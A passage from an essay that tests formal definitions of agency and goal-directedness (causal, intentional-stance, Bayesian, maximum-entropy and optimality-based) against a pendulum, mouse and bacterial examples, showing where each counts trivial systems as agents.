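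Sliding the magnet changes this curve, and the resting place moves to the new lowest point. If the energy were the same at every position, no force would act on the bob, and raising or lowering the energy by the same amount everywhere would not affect where it stopped. The arrow from the energy curve to the resting place therefore passes both checks. The procedure labels the resting place a decision and the energy its utility, where lower energy is better.

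Kenton and colleagues could exclude this case by their assumption that terminal arrows point only to decisions, but that would assume the answer. They could also point out that a bob can get stuck in a shallow dip with a deeper one further along, so it does not always follow the best policy, but real animals don't either. A better reply is that the force on the bob is the slope of the energy curve, so a law of nature ties the resting place to the curve. Nagel wanted to exclude pendulums for much the same reason. The theorem of Jørgensen and colleagues does not settle the case, because moving the magnet also changes the torque at each angle, so the detailed mechanisms are not independent.

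### Repeated games

The other choice is which variables to treat as mechanisms. A reader of the *Discovering Agents* post objected that the formalism draws no clear boundary between mechanisms and other variables, and that people can change a policy after a single event. A co-author replied that the division arises naturally when the same situation repeats, and pointed to an example in the paper.

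The example is a bandit algorithm, which repeatedly chooses between options with unknown odds, like a gambler choosing between slot machines. Its choice and reward in round one both affect its policy in round two. If a modeller removes that choice and reward from the diagram, an arrow runs directly from the odds in round one to the policy in round two. Merging the two rounds then gives an arrow from the odds to the policy. Mechanisms are thus the variables that persist across rounds, such as the odds and the policy, while object-level variables, such as the choice and the reward, belong to a single round.

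This also suggests a way to rule out the resting bob as an agent. The odds affect the bandit's policy only through the rewards it has received, so erasing its record of those rewards would stop it adapting. After someone slides the magnet, the bob comes to rest in the new place on the first trial, regardless of earlier trials. One could therefore require an agent to adapt through information about the effects of its actions. Kenton and colleagues do not impose this condition, and it would need an account of information that covered both a gambler's winnings and a friend's warning.

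Even with repetition, the modeller has to choose how long to wait for a system to adapt and what to count as part of the system. If a heater cools a house for a week, the owner will probably call an electrician, who will rewire the thermostat. The house and its residents, taken as one system, adapt within two weeks, but the thermostat would not have adapted by itself in a century.

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, a group that includes some of the paper's authors, later treated adaptation as a matter of degree. They list speed of adaptation among several dimensions of agency, along with effectiveness and the range of changes a system can handle. For example, a cold person puts on a coat, while a species may take many generations to grow warmer fur. On their view, a human is more agentic than a fish and a fish more agentic than a thermostat, which is now at the low end of the scale. A scale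 also helps with an awkward result of the original test, which counts a simple bandit as an agent but not an expert controller with a frozen policy. MacDermott and others have also proposed a numerical measure of goal-directedness.

### Evolution and chemical systems

Natural selection passes the test if one applies the test to a population over many generations. Pale moths are hard to see on pale bark. If soot darkens the bark, birds catch more of the pale moths, and eventually most of the population is dark, although no individual moth adapts. If the birds hunted by smell, so that colour made no difference to survival, the soot would not darken the population. The population also meets the stricter condition suggested by the bandit, because the soot changes the moths' colours through its effect on which earlier moths survived.

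Veit (2021), in *Samir Okasha's Philosophy*, observes that popular culture often treats evolution as an agent, with "mother nature" choosing the best traits. The causal definition gives this talk some basis, since the consequences of a colour do explain why it spreads. It is less clear that any single thing is the agent. Barandiaran and colleagues required an agent to distinguish itself from its surroundings, which a scattered population of moths hardly does. Counting evolution as an agent seems acceptable for finding out which effects a process is directed at, but it is a false positive if the aim is to find individuals that act.

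Learning alone isn't enough to pass the procedure. In *Evolution of Associative Learning in Chemical Networks*, McGregor, Vasas and colleagues (2012) used simulated evolution to produce chemical networks that learn which features of their environment go together, as Pavlov's dogs learned that a bell meant food. Such a network could learn the association even if its response changed nothing, so it fails the third step. A chemical version of the bandit would pass because it would learn from the results of its actions.

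Experiments on bacteria provide a test of the causal view. Egbert, Barandiaran and Di Paolo (2010), in *A Minimal Model of Metabolism-Based Chemotaxis*, review evidence on how bacteria swim towards chemicals. Experiments in the 1960s showed *E. coli* swimming towards substances that it could not metabolise, even though this brought it no food. When researchers block the ability of *Azospirillum brasilense* to metabolise one attractant, however, it stops swimming towards that attractant but still swims towards others. Blocking metabolism changes what the swimming achieves, so this bacterium changes its behaviour when the effects of that behaviour change.

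Egbert and colleagues reproduce some of this behaviour with a simple simulated cell. The cell either swims straight or tumbles to a random direction, and its chance of tumbling is proportional to the amount of a substance that its metabolism produces. The cell therefore tumbles in place when it is well fed and swims elsewhere when it is hungry.

This cell passes if the action is gathering where the food is, because it gathers there only when the food nourishes it. If every cell received the same nourishment wherever it went, whatever the amount, none would gather there. But if the action is tumbling, the cell fails for the same reason as the thermostat. It follows a fixed rule linking tumbling to nourishment, and would keep following it even if tumbling did not affect its nourishment.

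## Agency as the explanation that predicts best

The simulated hungry cell passed the causal test under one description of its behaviour and failed it under another. Someone who accepts that result might ask which description predicts the cell better. On this approach, a system is an agent if the best way to predict it is to work out what it is trying to achieve.

### The intentional stance and the lectern

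*True Believers* (Dennett, 1981) distinguishes three ways of predicting what something will do. From the physical stance, one finds out what it is made of and applies the laws of physics. From the design stance, one assumes that it will do what its designer intended, which is how most people predict when an alarm clock will ring. From the intentional stance, one treats it as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe and want given its situation, and predicts that it will act accordingly. People take the intentional stance toward each other all the time, and it also works on clams and chess computers. Dennett mentions an electrician who applied it to lightning, protecting a water pump by giving the lightning a more obvious path to the ground.

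In *True Believers*, Dennett holds that a system has beliefs and desires if treating it as though it does predicts its behaviour reliably and in many respects. This test risks counting everything as a believer. For example, we could suppose that the lectern in his lecture room believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there, which correctly predicts that it will not move. Dennett excludes the lectern because everyone already knew what it would do, and he had chosen its beliefs and desires to fit. *Dennett and the Intentional Stance* gives the usual form of this answer, that the physical stance predicts the lectern's behaviour just as well.

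The same answer seems to exclude the pendulum. Two numbers and an equation give its angle at every moment. The hypothesis that it wants to hang straight down predicts where it ends up, but not that a bob released at 20 degrees will swing through the middle and reach 12 degrees on the other side a second later. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) argue similarly in *Agents and Devices* that anyone who thinks a falling stone wants to reach the ground still has to explain why its path is a parabola.

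This answer appears to make agency depend on how much the observer knows. The philosopher Robert Nozick imagined Martians so good at physics that they could predict the stock market particle by particle. To them, people might be as simple as thermostats are to us. Dennett replies that when a broker orders 500 shares of General Motors, the Martians could predict the exact movements of the broker's fingers on the phone. But they would not see what those movements have in common with the countless others that would have placed the same order and had the same effect on the market. He says people can choose whether to adopt the intentional stance, but the facts about whether it works are "perfectly objective".

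The pendulum also has a pattern of this kind. The bob ends up hanging at rest after countless different releases and gusts, and a Martian who tracked only molecules would miss that too. Bedau's elaborate pendulum is a harder case. Hardly anyone could predict its exact motion, which depends on the traffic on the Golden Gate Bridge, but anyone can predict that the bob will stay near the magnet.

A defender of the intentional stance can reply that an attractor is enough to describe how a pendulum settles, and that attributing beliefs to it adds nothing. A stockbroker's order depends on what the broker believes about General Motors, so a false news report could change it, but no false report could change where a pendulum settles. A thermostat just qualifies as a believer by this standard, because a lamp beside its sensor makes it act as though the whole room were warm. Dennett treats it as about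 the poorest example of a believer worth discussing. If someone connected the thermostat to different equipment, the state we call its belief that the room is cold could control the water level in a tank instead. A thermostat that could also recognise shivering people, buy its own fuel and work out that it was in Winnipeg in December would be much harder to reuse in this way, and its states would be more definitely about the temperature of a room.

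### Agents, devices and Bayes' rule

Orseau and colleagues turn the choice between stances into a calculation. An observer watches a system receive inputs and produce outputs, and compares two kinds of explanation. A device explanation gives a rule from inputs to outputs. An agent explanation gives a utility function and assumes that the system usually picks the output that does best by it. The observer starts by giving the two kinds equal probability and updates by Bayes' rule, so that

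probability that the system is an agent = A / (A + D).

Here A is the probability that the agent explanations, taken together, gave to the system's actual outputs, and D is the corresponding probability for the device explanations.

Within each kind of explanation, the observer has to decide in advance how much weight to give each one. One standard choice gives a description n bits long a weight of 2^(−n), so each extra bit halves the weight. But if the weighting ignores computing time, a device description can include a general-purpose planning program, and redescribing any agent as a device then adds only the fixed length of that program. Penalising slow computations largely removes this problem, but the penalty doesn't apply to the planning in agent explanations, so everything may start to look like an agent. Orseau and colleagues suggest compensating by counting each bit of a goal's description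 twice.

They discuss two cases informally before running any experiments. The thermostat is a borderline case because "if the temperature is below the setting, start heating" and "keep the temperature close to the setting" are about equally simple. The second case is the policy network of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. The network only reacts to the current position, but describing it mechanically would take a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers, while "it wants to win" is very short.

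The experiments use a triangle that moves around a grid containing walls and four coloured balloons. Under the device explanation, the triangle responds only to its last move and the contents of the next square, which still allows about 10^14 different rules. Under the agent explanation, it heads for one of the balloons by the shortest route, with an unknown error rate. The table gives each explanation's score, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it assigned to the moves. Lower scores are better, and a difference of 1 means that the better explanation assigned the moves about 2.7 times the probability.

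| What the triangle did | Cost as a device | Cost as an agent | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 | Device |
| Followed the walls | 20.1 | 45.6 | Device |
| Went straight to the magenta balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | Agent |
| Reached the blue balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | 83.5 | 72.0 | Agent |
| Headed for one balloon, then another | 64.5 | 30.3 | Agent |
| Moved at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 | Device (92 per cent) |

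The blue balloon result is encouraging because the triangle still counted as an agent even though it took nearly twice as long as it needed to. Definitions that require success or efficiency have trouble with such cases. The change of balloon counted as an agent's behaviour only because the agent explanations allowed for occasional changes of goal. Without that allowance, they would have scored 92.1, worse than the device explanations. Allowing for changes of goal partly answers Okasha's complaint that people drop one goal and take up another.

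The random walk shows a limit of the method. Assuming that all four directions were equally likely at every step would have given a score of 138.6, better than either explanation's (lower is better). The verdict of 92 per cent therefore means only that the device explanations were the less bad of the two.

### The pendulum as a series of pushes

Orseau and colleagues do not apply their method to a pendulum, but their formulas make this easy. Suppose an observer checks a pendulum 20 times, 10 with the bob on each side of the middle, and records only which side the bob is on and which way gravity's torque pushes it. Every push is towards the middle.

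The device explanations cover every possible tendency to push left or right on each side, all equally probable in advance. Under them, the observed pushes have a probability of 1/11 for each side, or 1/121 in total. The agent explanation is that the system tries to get nearer the middle, with an unknown rate of error. Under it, the same pushes have a probability of 1/21. If the two kinds of explanation start out equally probable, the probability that the pendulum is an agent is 121/142, or 85 per cent, and watching it for longer would raise the figure.

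The agent explanation predicts better because one goal covers both sides, while the device explanations need a separate fact to be learned for each side. An observer who knew some physics would have begun with a better device explanation, that gravity always pushes the bob towards the middle. If that explanation gets a tenth of the devices' weight, the probability that the pendulum is a device rises to 69 per cent after 20 pushes and 91 per cent after 100. But one could equally give a tenth of the agents' weight to an agent that never makes mistakes, and then the two kinds of explanation are almost equally probable, as they are for the thermostat.

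Whether physics predicts the pendulum more efficiently than a desire to be in the middle depends on how detailed the prediction has to be. The equation of motion gives the strength of every push and the timing of every swing, and we can predict very little about either from the desire. But for someone who records only whether the pendulum is on the left or the right, the physical explanation has hardly any advantage.

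### Maximum-entropy goal-directedness

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) also starts from the intentional stance, but it compares goal-based explanations with pure chance instead of device explanations. It defines maximum-entropy goal-directedness (MEG), a score for how much better a goal predicts a system's decisions than random guessing does.

In their example, a mouse sees cheese on its left or its right and moves one way or the other. To score the mouse, one first chooses a utility function, such as +1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it. One then needs to know what behaviour this utility function predicts, and since real agents make mistakes, there has to be a prediction for every level of competence. For each average utility that a policy could achieve, MacDermott and colleagues take the policy that achieves it while being otherwise as random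 as possible. For a single decision, these policies all have the form

probability of an option ∝ exp(β × expected utility of that option).

With β = 0 the choice is random, and as β grows the best option becomes certain. The score is then

MEG = max over β of the average of [log(probability of the option actually chosen) − log(1/n)],

where n is the number of options, the logarithms are natural, and the average is over what the system really does. When there are several decisions, one adds up the terms for each.

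A mouse that goes towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time scores 0.19. The best-fitting β gives its choices an average log probability of −0.50, compared with −0.69 for a coin toss, and the score is the difference. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores 0.69, or log 2, the maximum for a choice between two options. Multiplying every utility by ten or reversing its sign doesn't change the score, so a mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69. MacDermott and colleagues accept this, arguing that such consistent failure is unlikely to be an accident, but mention that one could give it a negative score instead.

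The measure was tested in a small simulated world where a program crosses a windy grid beside a cliff. Making a good policy more random lowered its score almost to zero. Widening the goal from one square to four, while keeping the policy optimal, lowered the score for the stated goal from 37.8 to 18.9. Many policies do well when the goal is easy, so doing well is weaker evidence that a policy is aiming at it.

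### A pendulum with the highest possible score

The standard pendulum fits this scheme easily. We can treat the direction of gravity's torque as a decision between left and right, and define utility as closeness to the centre a tenth of a second later. A bob released from rest at 20 degrees will have moved to about 19 degrees by then. An equally strong torque the other way would have moved it to about 21. The torque always points in the direction that gives higher utility, whichever side the bob is on, so the utility function predicts it perfectly. The pendulum scores log 2 per decision, the same as the mouse that never misses the cheese.

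This result depends on the assumption that the torque could have gone either way. The score compares the goal's prediction with a coin toss, although anyone who has seen a pendulum could predict the torque better than that. If the model allowed only the direction in which gravity pushes, n would be 1 and the score would be log 1, which is zero. Dennett excluded the lectern because its supposed desires predicted nothing that people did not already know. MEG does not take into account what people already know, so it cannot exclude a system for that reason.

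As a safeguard, MacDermott and colleagues prove that a system scores zero for any utility function it cannot affect. This does not rule out the pendulum, because the direction of the torque affects where the bob goes. An experimenter could confirm that effect with a motor at the pivot. The experiment would show that the bob moves differently under a different torque, but not that the pendulum could have produced one.

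The score also changes greatly with small changes to the model. Suppose there are four options, a hard or a gentle push in either direction, with hard pushes twice as strong, and gravity supplies the gentle push towards the centre. A hard push towards the centre would bring the bob closer, so the pendulum no longer takes the best option. Even the best-fitting β gives that gentle push a probability of only 0.31, and the score falls to 0.21 out of a possible 1.39. If the model instead covers many decisions in a row and rewards closeness to the centre over the whole swing, a good policy would usually start braking before the bob reached the centre, which gravity never does.

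MacDermott and colleagues warn about this kind of sensitivity. In the extreme case, any deterministic policy gets the highest score if the target is its own actions and the range of utility functions is wide enough. This result is closely related to the proof that every deterministic system fits some utility function. They recommend choosing targets that exclude the system's actions, but this does not rule out the pendulum, because the target above was the position of the bob. They also note that the score reflects only the situations the system has been in, and suggest combining it with interventions like those Kenton and colleagues used. That would help with the pendulum as much as the causal test does.

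### Whether agency depends on a frame of reference

One pendulum can have several scores, which is consistent with Abel and colleagues' argument that agency has no value until someone chooses a frame of reference. The frame settles four things: the system's boundary, the variables that decide whether it causes its own actions, the principle that separates real goals from trivial ones, and the changes in behaviour that count as adapting. These correspond to four conditions for agency, adapted from Barandiaran and colleagues, which Abel and colleagues consider one at a time.

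The physicist Niels Bohr gave the example of a person holding a stick, where the stick can count as part of the person or as part of what the person is touching, depending on the activity. Computer programs also raise the problem of where to draw the boundary. If a program learns to act by means of a neural network, the agent might be the whole network or only its last few layers, with the earlier layers as part of its environment, and this choice can change which policy counts as best. Gravity, which supplies a pendulum's restoring force, acts from outside the system if the system is only the rod and the bob, but from within if it also includes the Earth.

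An agent must also be the source of its actions. When a wrecking ball knocks over a wall, the energy comes from the ball and its operator, whereas a bird flaps its own wings. Abel and colleagues rely on the causal method for this requirement, and its result depends on the choice of variables, as it did for the pendulum with a sliding magnet.

One can attribute to a rock the goal of rolling downhill, or even of convincing everyone that it is a rock. Dismissing these goals as trivial requires a principle, such as preferring simple goals or asking whether the goal is useful for prediction. Abel and colleagues count the choice of principle as part of the frame.

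The last condition is that the system adapts. The control theorist Lotfi Zadeh wrote in 1963 that every system is adaptive with respect to something. A fixed policy gives different outputs for different inputs, so it adapts if a change in output is enough, but not if the policy itself must change. The same distinction applies to the pendulum's torque.

The argument establishes that each judgement depends on an earlier choice. Abel and colleagues also call these choices arbitrary, a stronger claim that they do less to support. Two boundaries are both plausible for a person with a stick, but it doesn't follow that every boundary is equally good. They leave open how to choose a frame, and suggest that predictive power might be the criterion. If so, the frame that treats the torque as a free choice between left and right is poor, because it discards what we know about gravity.

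### Missing cheese, a stone and a black hole

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, go further and conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. They begin with three variations on the mouse:

- There is no cheese in the grid, so every policy is as good as every other, and wandering at random looks the same as searching for cheese.
- A stone takes the mouse's place. It cannot move, so again there is no difference between its best behaviour and random behaviour.
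- A black hole takes the cheese's place. The mouse ends up in it whichever way it goes.

They argue that the definition is too permissive because it would make a system goal-directed towards anything it cannot influence. However, the formula gives zero in all three cases. They acknowledge in a footnote that the mouse without cheese scores zero, but object that zero is also the highest score available there, so all behaviours are equally goal-directed. That misreads the score, which MacDermott and colleagues describe as a measure of evidence, so if every behaviour scores zero, none is evidence of a goal.

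Rajcic and Søgaard think the proof about utility functions that a system cannot affect already covers the stone. They are less sure about the black hole, because a modeller might say that the mouse's choices lead to different states with the same utility. But if every option has the same expected utility, every value of β gives the same random policy, so the score is zero even without the proof.

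The black hole example has a pendulum version. Let utility be 1 if the bob is within 1 degree of vertical after a minute and 0 otherwise, and let the decision be the direction of a single push lasting a tenth of a second, after which the pendulum swings as usual. The bob will be within 1 degree whichever way the push goes, so the score is zero. Zero seems more reasonable than log 2, but it depends on the 1-degree limit. If utility is based on the exact distance from vertical instead, the two pushes lead to distances that differ by at most a few trillionths of a degree, and the score returns to log 2 because it does not depend on the scale of the utilities. The three cases do not refute the measure, but this change in the score suggests that Rajcic and Søgaard are right about how much depends on the way someone sets up the model.

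Their other objections don't rely on extreme cases. One is that goals have no natural level of detail. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese may want that piece, any cheese, some ingredient of cheese, or an end to its hunger, and its behaviour in a small grid fits all of these. Another is that agents affect one another. If two mice compete for the cheese, what each should do depends on what the other will do, and the calculation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions.

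They also don't expect to settle the matter by looking inside a system. They trained up to 1,000 small linear networks, each on one of two classification tasks, then trained further classifiers to identify a network's task from its raw weights. These classifiers did no better than chance. The result is evidence against one simple way of finding goals in weights. It is weaker evidence that the weights don't encode goals, since running each network on examples of both tasks would probably have revealed which one it had learned.

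### Comparing systems within a stated frame

A quantity can depend on a frame of reference and still be worth measuring. *A Mathematical Theory of Value* (2026) gives energy as an example. It is fundamental to physics, although its value depends on the observer's frame. The paper concludes that a theory using such a quantity only has to make its frame explicit. Similarly, Rajcic and Søgaard do not consider measures of goal-directedness fundamentally misguided, as long as researchers state their assumptions and use the measures in suitable settings.

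The comparison with energy is somewhat too favorable to agency. Physicists have formulas for converting energy between frames, so a passenger who knows the train's speed can work out how much energy a ball has for someone on the platform. But no formula converts the pendulum's score with two options into its score with four. *To Throw a Stone with Six Birds* (2026) defines agents relative to several choices, including what counts as outside the system and how far ahead to look, and compares systems only when those choices match.

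*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) reports that agents moving through grids towards a set goal made the best possible move less often as the grids grew larger and the obstacles denser. People who define goals differently can still accept this result, because they would all count the same moves as best for reaching the set goal.

But matching the frames does not separate the pendulum from the mouse. If a steel bob hangs at rest and someone places a strong magnet at random a little to its left or right, the bob moves towards the magnet every time. The magnet's position corresponds to the cheese's position, the bob's direction corresponds to the mouse's choice, and the probabilities are identical. Both systems score log 2, and any other measure calculated from those variables and probabilities alone would also give them equal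 scores. Telling them apart requires information from outside the model, such as the fact that a single force law is enough to predict the bob's motion, while nobody has an equally short mechanical explanation of the mouse's behaviour.

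## The proof that every deterministic system is optimal for some goal

The model of the mouse and the magnet covered a single decision, but even knowing how each would respond to every possible sequence of inputs may not be enough to tell them apart. Suppose an observer with this knowledge calls a system an agent if its behaviour is the best possible way to achieve some goal. McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, show that every deterministic system then counts as an agent.

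The informal version of this point predates the theorem. Grace (2021) recounts the example of a creature that just twitches on the ground, and so maximises a utility function that gives 1 for doing whatever it does. The theorem goes further by covering systems that respond to what they sense and by supplying a goal that no other behaviour would serve equally well.

### Transducers and teleo-environments

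A transducer is a system described only by its inputs and outputs. At each step it produces an output, possibly at random, and then receives an input. The output and input together determine how it behaves from then on. Formally, it is a pair (p, t), where p gives the probability of each possible output and t assigns a new transducer to each combination of input and output.

A teleo-environment is an imagined world that the system interacts with. It takes the system's outputs and returns readings. At each step it also signals either success or nothing, but the system never receives this signal. A policy is optimal for a teleo-environment if no other policy has a higher probability of succeeding at least once. McGregor and colleagues treat the teleo-environment as a description of what the system believes and wants. It need not resemble the system's real surroundings, since a system can have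 false beliefs.

Optimality alone is too weak a condition, because every policy can meet it. In what McGregor and colleagues call the doom environment, success never comes, so all policies tie for best with a success probability of zero. Abel and colleagues discuss a reward function that is zero everywhere, which has the same effect. McGregor and colleagues therefore also ask when a policy is uniquely optimal, meaning that every other policy does worse. They prove that a policy is uniquely optimal for some teleo-environment if and only if it is deterministic.

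### How the proof works

The technical companion, *Formalising the intentional stance 2*, gives the proof. For any deterministic policy, it constructs a world that tests for exactly that policy:

1. At each step, the world returns a reading chosen at random, with every reading equally likely, and signals success with probability 3/4.
2. If the system's output is the one the policy would have produced, the test continues.
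3. After the first output that differs, the world turns into the doom environment.

The policy itself always passes, so its chance of no success in n steps is (1/4)^n. This shrinks towards zero as n grows, so the policy eventually succeeds with probability 1. Any other policy responds differently after some finite sequence of readings. There is some chance that this sequence occurs before any success, and the other policy then never succeeds, so its total probability of success is less than 1.

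The 3/4 is arbitrary, but success must never be certain. If it were, the policy could do anything afterwards without lowering its score, so the optimal policy would no longer be unique. Every reading must also be possible, because the policy's response to an impossible reading would not affect its score.

The other half of the theorem is that a randomised policy can tie for best but can't be the only best policy. For example, a system that tosses a coin between left and right is a mixture of a policy that starts with left and one that starts with right. Its probability of success is the average of theirs, so one of them must do at least as well as the mixture.

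### A world made for the pendulum

The theorem requires finitely many inputs and outputs and separate time steps, so the pendulum's motion must be divided into discrete values and steps. Each input is a reading that pairs one of 360 values of the bob's angle with one of 100 values of its angular velocity. The output is the torque on the bob, rounded to the nearest tenth of a newton-metre. The policy is the standard pendulum's law, torque = −9.8 × sin(angle) − angular velocity. If the bob is released from rest at 20 degrees, the first torque is 3.4 newton-metres towards the middle.

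The test world now reports angles and velocities at random and checks each torque against the formula. The pendulum is certain to succeed eventually. Another system that gives the wrong torque for one of the 36,000 readings, and not at the start, fails with a probability of about 1 in 432,000, which is enough to make the pendulum uniquely optimal.

The goal in this world is to produce the torques that the pendulum's law of motion gives, so the goal explains nothing that the law did not already explain. The world contains no bob for the torques to move, because the next angle is random whatever the pendulum does. Hanging at rest does not count toward the goal. A pendulum with a 2 kilogram bob would also come to rest, but its first torque would be wrong, so its chance of success would be 3/4.

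The same behaviour can be optimal both for a goal of obeying a table and for a more natural goal, such as getting near the middle. Suppose a system's only readings are "left" and "right" and its outputs are pushes in either direction. In its world, a push towards the middle brings success with probability 1/2, and a push away brings it with probability 1/4. The world also has a 1 in 10 chance of shutting down at each step, since otherwise every policy would eventually succeed. Pushing towards the middle every time is the only optimal policy here, as it is for the table goal.

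McGregor and colleagues contrast this with the classic theorems of decision theory, which derive a utility function from a person's preferences. That function is unique apart from simple changes, such as a change of scale. Here the observer starts from behaviour alone, and very different kinds of beliefs and goals can fit it.

### Beliefs that update as though the goal were unmet

Requiring the pendulum's supposed beliefs to make sense over time does not necessarily exclude it. McGregor and colleagues prove that an optimal policy remains optimal after each step for an updated version of its teleo-environment. Bayesian filtering, the standard method for updating beliefs about a changing situation, takes into account the latest output and reading. Their update also assumes that success has not yet occurred, even if it has. They call this value-laden filtering.

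Suppose only a system's first success counts, and it has a 90 per cent chance of succeeding on its first step. If it succeeds, it enters world X, where action A would bring a second success. If it fails, it enters world Y, where action B would bring its first. Its sensors give the same readings in both worlds. Choosing A leaves the overall chance of success at 90 per cent, while choosing B raises it to 100 per cent. Under the best policy, the system therefore acts as though it were certainly in Y, even though ordinary Bayesian reasoning makes X nine times as likely.

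An observer who inferred beliefs from this behaviour alone would attribute a belief that the evidence makes improbable. The mismatch comes from the goal, and the observer can remove it by imagining a slightly different world that never signals success more than once. Each policy has the same chance of success in that world as in the original, and ordinary Bayesian updating then works.

Requiring consistency over time does not exclude the pendulum. In its test world, only the torque required next changes from step to step. After a reading of 20 degrees at rest, the pendulum "believes" that it must supply 3.4 newton-metres or success becomes impossible. This belief always updates correctly because it is the law of motion applied to the latest reading.

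### Randomised policies and limited memory

Unique optimality is not a test for agency, because a pendulum passes it and a foraging cell fails. The cell simulated by Egbert and colleagues tumbles with a probability that depends on how well fed it is, so its policy is randomised, and no goal makes that policy the only optimal one among all possible policies. The same is true of a mouse that goes towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time.

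A defender could compare each system only with others that have the same limitations. McGregor and colleagues illustrate this with the absent-minded driver problem from decision theory. A driver on a motorway with identical exits wants to leave at the second one but can't remember passing the first. If the driver continues at each exit with probability p, the chance of success is p × (1 − p), which is highest at p = 1/2. Tossing a coin at each exit is therefore the only optimal policy for drivers with no memory, although it works just a quarter of the time. Since a randomised policy can be uniquely optimal within this restricted class, unique optimality is no longer equivalent to determinism.

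Restricting the comparison to a smaller class of policies can add systems to the list of those with a goal of their own, possibly readmitting some foraging cells, but it cannot remove the pendulum or any other deterministic system. A policy that beats every other policy also beats every other policy in any smaller class it belongs to.

Limited memory does affect the attribution of beliefs. Once the driver has passed the first exit, the optimal action in the updated problem is to turn off, but the driver still tosses a coin, so value-laden filtering fails. McGregor and colleagues prove that it works whenever policies in the class can be spliced, meaning that a system can follow one policy until a particular history occurs and then switch to another. A system with too little memory can't do this because it can't recognise when to switch.

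### Reading beliefs from internal states

The theorem uses only external behaviour, so perhaps we could tell whether a system has beliefs by examining its internal states. Biehl and Virgo (2022) propose a test of this kind in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a problem in which someone chooses actions to earn rewards without seeing the full situation. An observer assigns each internal state of the system a set of probabilities for the hidden situation. When the system receives an input, these probabilities must change according to Bayes' rule, and the system's output must be the best action given those probabilities. Biehl and Virgo propose calling the system and the problem together an agent.

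The example comes from a problem that Sondik solved in 1978, with two hidden situations, two actions and two possible readings. The machine stores one number between 0 and 1. It outputs action 1 if the number is below 0.1188 and action 2 otherwise, and a fixed formula changes the number after each reading. If the number starts at 0.5, reading 1 raises it to 0.648 and reading 2 lowers it to 0.12. A second reading of 2 lowers it to about 0.105, so the machine switches to action 1. These updates are plain arithmetic, but the number also equals the probability that a Bayesian would assign to the first hidden situation.

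Biehl and Virgo require the beliefs to be consistent, but they need not be correct. The hidden situation and the rewards may exist only in the interpretation. This sensibly allows for an agent that is wrong about the world, but it also lets any deterministic machine meet the definition. Suppose the hidden situation is an exact copy of the machine's own state and changes in the same way with each reading, and suppose the reward is 1 for the output the machine gives and 0 for any other. Under this interpretation, the machine is certain of the hidden situation, updates its beliefs correctly and always earns the reward. A pendulum would likewise be certain of its own angle and velocity, and be rewarded for obeying its own law of motion. Examining a system's internal state therefore helps to identify agents only if something also restricts the problems that an observer may invent.

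### Every good regulator has a model, however trivial

In 1970, Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby argued that anything that regulates a system well must be a model of that system. Their theorem covered only some regulators, and researchers in artificial life have built many simple robots that do their tasks with no apparent model. *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) proves a version that covers every regulator by changing what it means to have a model.

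The proof starts with an agent, an environment and a "good set" of combined states that an observer wants to maintain, such as the states in which a room is between 19 and 25 degrees. The agent is a good regulator if the good set contains a smaller, non-empty set of states, R, that the combined system never leaves once inside. R pairs each state of the agent with certain states of the environment, which the observer can treat as the ones the agent believes possible.

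These beliefs update consistently because a system that starts in R is still in R a step later. The agent's new beliefs therefore include every environment state compatible with its old beliefs, its action and its reading. They may include other states too, because Virgo and colleagues allow an agent to forget. Since R lies inside the good set, the agent always believes that its goal is currently met. The proof does little more than match each condition on R with a condition on beliefs.

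Even a doorstop can be interpreted as having a "belief" about the door, but it has only one state, so that belief never changes. Virgo and colleagues call such a model trivial and contrast it with a detective, whose beliefs change as clues rule out suspects. They would like a way to remove the trivial parts of an interpretation, but they do not attempt to develop one.

The pendulum can resemble either the doorstop or the detective, depending on where the observer draws the boundary between agent and environment. Let the good set be all states in which the bob is within 20 degrees of the vertical, and let R be all states with no more energy than a bob at rest at 20 degrees, about 0.6 joules. Friction only removes energy, so the pendulum never leaves R. If the agent is the pivot and the environment is the swinging bob, the agent has one unchanging belief, as the doorstop does. If the agent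 is instead the angle and the environment is the velocity, the agent's beliefs depend on its state, although the pendulum is the same. At 20 degrees it is certain that the velocity is zero, while at the middle it believes only that the bob is moving at no more than 1.1 metres per second. Varying beliefs are therefore not enough to distinguish a detective from a pendulum.

Virgo and colleagues accept that the observer chooses the boundary, the good set and the set R. They mention that this freedom could be reduced by scoring the choices numerically, or by letting the good set be the states in which the system still exists. The second option would bring back the accounts based on self-maintenance.

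### Goals that are shorter than the behaviour

These results show that "optimal for some goal" fails as a definition of agency. McGregor and colleagues call their theorem "in a sense a 'no-go theorem'" and see it as a challenge for anyone who hopes to detect agents from behaviour, including Orseau and colleagues. But the challenge depends on allowing any goal. McGregor and colleagues doubt that the test world would ever usefully explain a real agent, and acknowledge that their framework cannot rank one attribution above another.

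One restriction is to require that the goal and the imagined world together have a shorter description than the policy. The test world fails because its description contains the whole policy. The goal of winning at Go, an example from Orseau and colleagues, passes easily. They also weight goals by length, which favors shorter ones.

As with those weights, the comparison has to include computing time, because "do what is best for this goal" is a short description of any uniquely optimal policy. A description of perfect play at Go that a computer could follow quickly would be enormous, while the pendulum's torque takes only one sine, one multiplication and one subtraction to calculate. No goal is likely to have a much shorter description than that, so the pendulum does not qualify as an agent. Neither does a simple thermostat, and a bacterium with a simple enough rule might not either. The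 restriction excludes the pendulum because it makes agency depend on how hard the behaviour is to produce.

A preference for simple explanations doesn't reliably find a system's real goal if the system can make mistakes. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) treats behaviour as the result of a reward function and a planner, which turns rewards into actions. Any policy can be explained by a planner that seeks a reward for following that policy, one that avoids the opposite reward, or one that ignores rewards and just follows the policy. All three explanations are close to the simplest possible. Assuming that the system plans perfectly avoids much of this problem, but people and animals such as woodpeckers don't plan perfectly.

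### Goals fixed in advance

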